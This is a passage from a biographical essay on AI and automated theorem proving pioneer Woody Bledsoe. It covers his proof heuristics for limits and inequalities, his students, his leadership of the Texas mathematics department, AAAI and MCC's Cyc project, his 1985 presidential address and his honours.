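For the sum, A is f(x) − L₁ and B is f(x) + g(x) − (L₁ + L₂). Subtracting A from B leaves g(x) − L₂, which is l, and k is 1. M only has to be greater than 1, so 2 will do. The program must then show that |f(x) − L₁| < ε/4, which the assumption about f guarantees within some distance δ₁ of a. It must also show that |g(x) − L₂| < ε/2, which the assumption about g guarantees within some δ₂. The smaller of δ₁ and δ₂ works for both, which completes the proof.

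M looks unnecessary here because k is just 1. It matters for the product of two functions, where the program has to split f(x)g(x) − L₁L₂ into

g(x)·(f(x) − L₁) + L₁·(g(x) − L₂)

Now k is g(x), which changes with x, so the program must show that g(x) stays below some fixed M near a. This is true because g(x) is close to L₂ there.

The program proved the product theorem and that differentiable functions are continuous. These were impressive results for 1971. As late as 1997, Melis wrote that existing theorem provers and proof planners could not prove the product theorem, and proved it by rebuilding some of the 1971 heuristics inside a more general system.

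Another advantage, Ganesalingam and Gowers note, was that the heuristic did not interfere when a proof didn't need it, whereas irrelevant axioms can badly slow a resolution program. But it was designed for proofs about limits, and other areas of mathematics needed different heuristics. Melis suspects the work became so little known because it was this narrow.

### Chaining and variable elimination

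Bledsoe never gave up resolution entirely, and some of his strongest later results came from adapting it to handle inequalities. The basic axiom for inequalities is that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. Resolution can combine this axiom with itself to produce a longer clause (if w < x, x < y and y < z, then w < z), which can be combined again, and so on. It can also combine the axiom with almost any other clause that contains "<". In 1989 Bledsoe wrote a paper on the problems such axioms cause, using the limit of a sum as his example.

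In 1980 he and his student Larry Hines proposed replacing the troublesome axioms with two rules. Chaining infers a < c directly from a < b and b < c, so the program doesn't need the transitivity axiom as a clause. Variable elimination does the same for the axiom that there is a number between any two real numbers. Suppose the clause "x ≤ a or x ≥ b" holds for every number x. Then no number lies strictly between a and b, which is only possible if b ≤ a. The program can therefore eliminate x by replacing the clause with b ≤ a.

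The rules are simple, but it was hard to prove that they were complete. Bledsoe, Kenneth Kunen and Robert Shostak published a partial result in 1985, and Hines finished the proof in 1992. The memorial lists four theorems that Hines and Bledsoe's program proved with them:

- the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits
- applying one continuous function after another gives a continuous function
- a nonempty, closed and bounded set of real numbers has a largest element
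- the intermediate value theorem

The intermediate value theorem implies that a continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other must be zero somewhere in between. A standard proof takes the set of points where the function is not positive and looks at its least upper bound, the smallest number that no member exceeds. The proof depends on choosing that set, which rules for inequalities don't supply. Gérard Huet had published a general procedure for finding such sets in 1973, but it was even less efficient than resolution. Bledsoe's 1977 alternative always chose the largest set that met the conditions. It covered fewer cases than Huet's procedure but was good enough for many theorems in analysis and topology.

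### Proof by analogy

In his last years Bledsoe worked mainly on programs that prove a theorem by adapting the proof of a similar one. Given an outline of the old proof, such a program matches its symbols to those of the new theorem and tries to follow the same steps. If a step fails, the program works out what extra condition would have made the step succeed, then changes an earlier choice to meet that condition.

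The main example was a theorem about theorem proving, that Boyer's locking is complete for clauses without variables. The program used the excess literal proof for ordinary resolution as its guide. On its first attempt it found that it needed a condition on which literals to choose when splitting a clause, and with that condition added, the second attempt succeeded. The test was fairly favourable, since Boyer had used the same method to prove the theorem more than twenty years earlier. But finding the missing condition is a real part of a mathematician's work, and the program did it without a person pointing out where the old proof broke down.

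### Boyer and the other students

Both the memorial and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe* list 16 doctoral students, from 1968 to 1994. Of these students, Boyer had the most influence on theorem proving. He and J Strother Moore wrote a family of provers, including NQTHM and ACL2, that engineers use mainly to verify software and hardware.

Ganesalingam and Gowers call Moore a student of Bledsoe's too, but Moore is on neither list. In his thesis, though, Moore (1973) thanks Bledsoe for help and encouragement. The thesis describes a new prover that didn't use resolution and could automatically use induction, the method of proving something for 0 and then showing that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next.

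The Boyer–Moore provers, like Bledsoe's, used one-way simplification as a main tool. They arranged their heuristics in a "waterfall", always applying the least risky one that worked. One of the provers proved, with users suggesting intermediate steps, that no program can decide in every case whether another program will eventually stop. Bledsoe wrote a series of loosely related provers for different problems, but Boyer and Moore insisted on a single program for many. Their work partly inspired Alan Bundy's group at Edinburgh, which developed the proof planning that Melis later applied to Bledsoe's limit theorems.

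### How the two approaches fared

Resolution and related search methods did much better than Bledsoe expected in 1977. Faster programs and better search strategies settled open questions in mathematics. The most famous was the Robbins conjecture, that a certain short axiom is enough to define a Boolean algebra. It had been open for six decades. In 1996, the year after Bledsoe died, William McCune's program EQP proved it in eight days of computer time. Bledsoe's programs produced no comparable result. Mathematicians already knew most of the theorems he is known for proving by machine.

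However, the search programs succeeded on problems that suited them. According to the memorial, they typically started from a few hand-picked axioms, often with the definitions already expanded, and rarely had to do algebra. Bledsoe was working on ordinary calculus, where definitions, algebra and inequalities all matter at once. His methods were better at finding short routes through this material, but he had to work out many of the routes himself and build them into the program.

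Ganesalingam and Gowers, who were building a human-oriented prover themselves, think Bledsoe's tradition in mathematics died out because funding fell and his students had to move to more commercial work. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bledsoe still had a government research grant in the 1990s, and its abstract on Grantome, a database of grants, lists "large-step" methods among its aims. The effort of writing new heuristics for every area of mathematics probably also contributed.

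By late 2026, AI systems were finding proofs far beyond any that either approach produced in Bledsoe's lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This conjecture from the 1970s implies that no efficient method can calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, using only addition and multiplication. Both companies released a paper for human readers and a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Bledsoe and Gilbert wanted their proof checker to do the same job in 1966.

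## How did Bledsoe lead and speak for the AI field, and how was he honoured?

Bledsoe left Panoramic partly to get away from administration, but by 1967 he was running the mathematics department in Austin. Over the next two decades he chaired the field's main conference, built up a corporate AI laboratory and led the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

### The mathematics department

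Bledsoe chaired the department for two years from 1967 and for another two from 1973. When he first took over, the faculty was split over teaching. One camp followed R. L. Moore, a mathematician in his eighties (not the J Strother Moore of the Boyer–Moore provers), who taught entirely by question and answer. He gave no lectures and forbade books, so his students had to find the proofs themselves. The other camp taught in the ordinary way.

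The quarrel spread beyond the classroom. Leonard Gillman, who succeeded Bledsoe as chair, recalled in *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe* that Moore's supporters tried to stop the library from buying any mathematics books. But they could point to results, since three of Moore's former students were members of the National Academy of Sciences.

Bledsoe's sympathies were with Moore. As an undergraduate at Utah he had taken a course in Moore's style and had proved for himself that the Riemann integral, which defines the area under a graph, exists for every continuous function. The thrill of doing so made him decide to become a mathematician. Even so, he seems to have kept the peace. Gillman, the next chair, said he "somehow managed to hold the whole thing together". Gillman was speaking for a tribute a few months after Bledsoe's death, but he would have had to deal with any damage, so his opinion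 deserves some weight. By 1975, when Bledsoe's second term ended, the faculty had doubled.

### From IJCAI to AAAI

In the 1970s AI researchers had only one regular general meeting, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held every two years. Bledsoe was chairman of the 1977 conference and a trustee from 1978 to 1983. Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University was program chairman in 1977. In *The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)*, Reddy (2005) recalls how much work organizing the conference was for people who also had to teach and do research. That experience, and preparing the 1979 conference as its general chairman, convinced him that the field needed a permanent society with its own staff.

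In the summer of 1979, on his way to the conference in Tokyo, Reddy met Bledsoe and two colleagues, Don Walker and Bruce Buchanan, at a restaurant in Menlo Park to settle the details. Buchanan (2005) writes in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that they had trouble choosing a name, because "artificial intelligence" was controversial even among AI researchers. They kept the term for lack of a better one, and liked that the initials AAAI resembled those of the AAAS, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Reddy also signed Bledsoe up at the meeting for the first council and an early turn as president.

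Bledsoe became president-elect in 1983. On 8 August 1984 he took over from John McCarthy at the association's annual meeting in Austin, which he had helped organise. He was the sixth president and the last to serve a one-year term before terms were extended to two years.

According to the minutes of the Austin meeting (AAAI, 1985), the association's membership had risen from 3,000 to 6,100 in a year. By the end of March 1985 it was 8,651. The conference took in about $900,000, including $537,000 from tutorials, which had about 2,600 attendees. The council was worried about "inequities and excesses" in what the tutorial speakers earned, and left Bledsoe to appoint a committee to look into it. He was also to appoint committees on the trade exhibits and on long-range planning. The minutes don't record how well he carried out these assignments, but they suggest that a good part of the job was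 managing the money that had come into AI.

### MCC and Cyc

By then Bledsoe also worked for MCC, a consortium that 20 American computer companies had formed in 1983 to do advanced research together. They formed it partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, which aimed to build computers that could understand human language, reason and learn. The companies based MCC in Austin and hired Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral, to lead it. Inman had directed the National Security Agency and been deputy director of the CIA.

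Bledsoe offered to help, and Inman asked him to run the AI group as a vice president. He took leave from the university and started in the spring of 1984. Boyer also took leave and joined him. According to UT News' *That Time a UT Professor and AI Pioneer Wound Up on the Unabomber's List*, MCC delivered an early program called Proteus to its member companies in 1985. MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc, which began when Bledsoe phoned Douglas Lenat.

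Bledsoe and Lenat had known each other since 1977–78, when Bledsoe spent a semester's sabbatical with Lenat at Carnegie Mellon. Lenat later moved to Stanford and wrote a series of four articles on heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a program's search. Writing them gradually convinced him that machine learning, theorem proving and language understanding were all "hitting a brick wall" because programs lacked common sense. He wanted to build a very large store of everyday knowledge. Few funders would pay for something so slow and uncertain, but MCC existed to take long-term risks. Bledsoe saw that the project suited MCC, called Lenat, and introduced him to Inman. Lenat recalled that the combination of the two men was "irresistible", and he moved to Austin to start the project.

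A made-up example shows what such a store is for. Suppose one database records that a man died in 1970 and another that he bought a car in 1980. Any person would see that something is wrong, but a program has no reason to object unless it knows two further facts:

1. Someone who buys a thing is alive when they buy it.
2. Someone who has died is not alive at any later time.

The first rule implies that the man was alive in 1980 and the second that he was not, so the program can now report a contradiction. Nobody would put either rule in a car dealer's database, because everyone who uses it already knows them. Cyc's staff had to write down such facts about all of everyday life in a formal language that a computer could reason with. Dozens of people worked on it, and Lenat called them "ontological engineers".

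Cyc stayed at MCC for more than ten years and became an independent company, Cycorp, in January 1995. Lenat wrote a year later that he had expected the technology to help people query computers in English, and that it had also proved useful for combining databases. He was describing his own company's product in a tribute to the man who had hired him, and he gave no measurements of how well it worked.

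Lenat was right that programs needed a great deal of everyday knowledge to handle ordinary language, but Cyc never became the common foundation for AI that he had wanted. The language models of the 2020s learned most of their everyday knowledge from huge collections of text rather than from hand-written rules. In 1984, Bledsoe could hardly have known this would happen, because computers lacked the text and power for it. Cyc was a reasonable bet for a consortium that wanted to take big risks, although it was very expensive because people had to enter the knowledge by hand.

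### "I Had a Dream"

Bledsoe gave his presidential address on 19 August 1985 at the University of California, Los Angeles. IJCAI was also held there that week, and its technical sessions started the next day. The speech is the earliest in AAAI's online collection of presidential addresses.

He began with a daydream from 25 years earlier, of a computer with eyes, ears, arms and legs as well as a brain. It would recognise faces, talk and write fluently, and help people with their work. He called this machine a "computer friend" in the published text, *I Had a Dream* (Bledsoe, 1986). He said he was simply excited by the idea of a machine that acted like a human being, and had not dreamed of it as a way to make money, help his country, or even help the poor and handicapped. When he "awoke", he decided to quit his job and spend the rest of his life helping to build the machine.

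He must have meant his job at Panoramic, since he left Sandia for it in 1960, twenty-five years before the speech. His account probably simplifies what happened. He and Browning had already built a program that read letters, and their 1959 paper gave a more modest motive, making reliable decisions with unreliable circuits. And although he may not have dreamed of helping his country, defence and intelligence agencies paid for most of Panoramic's work. He could still have had the daydream, but it describes his hopes better than it explains how he made a living.

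Bledsoe admitted that researchers had not reached many of the big goals. He joked that Shakey, a mobile robot from the Stanford Research Institute, "liked shaking more than running". But he was annoyed with critics who faulted AI researchers for not "jumping to infinity" in one leap. He argued that nobody objects when scientists work step by step towards fusion power or a cure for cancer. In the same way, he thought a program that converses in a restricted form of English should count as a step towards the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He said he knew of no case where "naysayers" had helped with a discovery.

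The comparison is fair about patience but weaker on whether the steps lead to the goal. A program that handles restricted English is progress towards ordinary conversation only if its methods still work without the restrictions, and critics could reasonably doubt that they would. Lenat, who worked in the field himself, had come to a similar doubt. Bledsoe evidently took it seriously, because he had hired Lenat and, in the address, recommended research on both large knowledge bases and common-sense reasoning. He also recommended work on machine learning and on reasoning by analogy, which became his own main subject in his last years.

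Some of the sharpest criticism at the time came from AI researchers themselves. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel on whether the field was promising too much, held at the 1984 Austin conference where Bledsoe became president. Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. His worst case was that within five years the Fifth Generation project and every start-up would fail, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, and nobody could get funding for anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter". McDermott thought even a mild version unlikely, but one came in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and some of the military funding ended.

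Roger Schank, also of Yale, complained instead that expectations were too low, because researchers had forgotten that they were there to do science and were leaving to build products. He admitted that he had overpromised too. Ten years earlier, when a colleague warned him that his goals were too hard, he had replied that he could reach them in ten years, but he had not. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, was calmer. He saw "a strong, healthy interest" in government and expected the funding to continue.

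In his address, Bledsoe, like Schank, wanted young people to choose research and thought it should be exciting. He told them to set a goal and pursue it impatiently: "I've never seen a content researcher who was worth his salary." He warned against studying a promising idea forever, because that costs more than trying it. Instead, he said, they should "waste a little money" on an early experiment, analyse what happened, change the theory and carry on. He thought anyone unwilling to do the analysis should not get research funds. He also advised them not to spend too long praising other people's work, since only a contribution of their own would satisfy them.

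This is good advice for a researcher, and it matches how Bledsoe worked, from the many variations on the n-tuple method to the series of provers at Texas. But he was defending AI against people who expected too little of it, and his advice doesn't address McDermott's worry about customers who expected too much. Researchers can learn from a small failure, but a company that bought an AI system because of someone's promises may buy no more if the system fails.

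The panel also heard from Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, who had found people anxious that computers would invade their privacy, take their jobs and make them feel like cogs in a machine. He urged AI researchers to take a position on these problems, as physicists did on arms control. The memorial quotes only a small part of Bledsoe's five-page address. The quoted passages don't mention any danger from intelligent machines, but they don't show whether he raised the subject elsewhere in the address or what he thought about it.

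### Honours

Bledsoe went back to the university in 1987 and retired in 1994. Most of his honours date from this period:

- **Ashbel Smith Professorship of Mathematics and Computer Science**, a named post at Texas that he held for several years.
- **Peter O'Donnell Jr. Chair in Computing Systems**, another named post, from 1987 until he retired.
- **IJCAI Distinguished Service Award, 1991**, presumably for his work as conference chairman and trustee.
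- **Milestone Award of the American Mathematical Society, 1991**, for research in automated theorem proving. He was the third person to receive it.
- **Herbrand Award, 1994**, for distinguished contributions to automated reasoning.
- **A hall at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), 2001**. Norman (2001), in *Bledsoe Honored*, passes on the news from Jörg Siekmann of Saarbrücken that the centre had named one of the halls in its new building after him.

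The Milestone citation gives the most specific account of why he mattered to his colleagues. It credits him with "inspiring and guiding this field for over twenty years", and singles out his use of both resolution and other methods, his work on inequalities and his interactive provers. It names no particular theorem, which seems right because his influence came more from his methods and students than from any single proof.

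In April 1996 an FBI agent phoned Bledsoe's widow, Virginia, to warn her about suspicious packages. Investigators had found his name in the papers of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had sent bombs to scientists and others he associated with modern technology. Inman told a newspaper that he wasn't surprised, given Bledsoe's fame in AI, as UT News reports.

The most personal tribute was a Festschrift, a book of essays in a scholar's honour. In 1991 researchers from around the world came to a conference at the University of Texas for Bledsoe's seventieth birthday. Boyer edited the papers as *Automated Reasoning: Essays in Honor of Woody Bledsoe*. The book opens with the Boyers' 31-page biographical sketch.

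Not all of the essays were about automated reasoning, despite the title. Hans Bremermann, who had worked with Bledsoe on evolutionary search at Panoramic, wrote "How the Brain Adjusts Synapses—Maybe" with R. W. Anderson. The essay looks back on that work.
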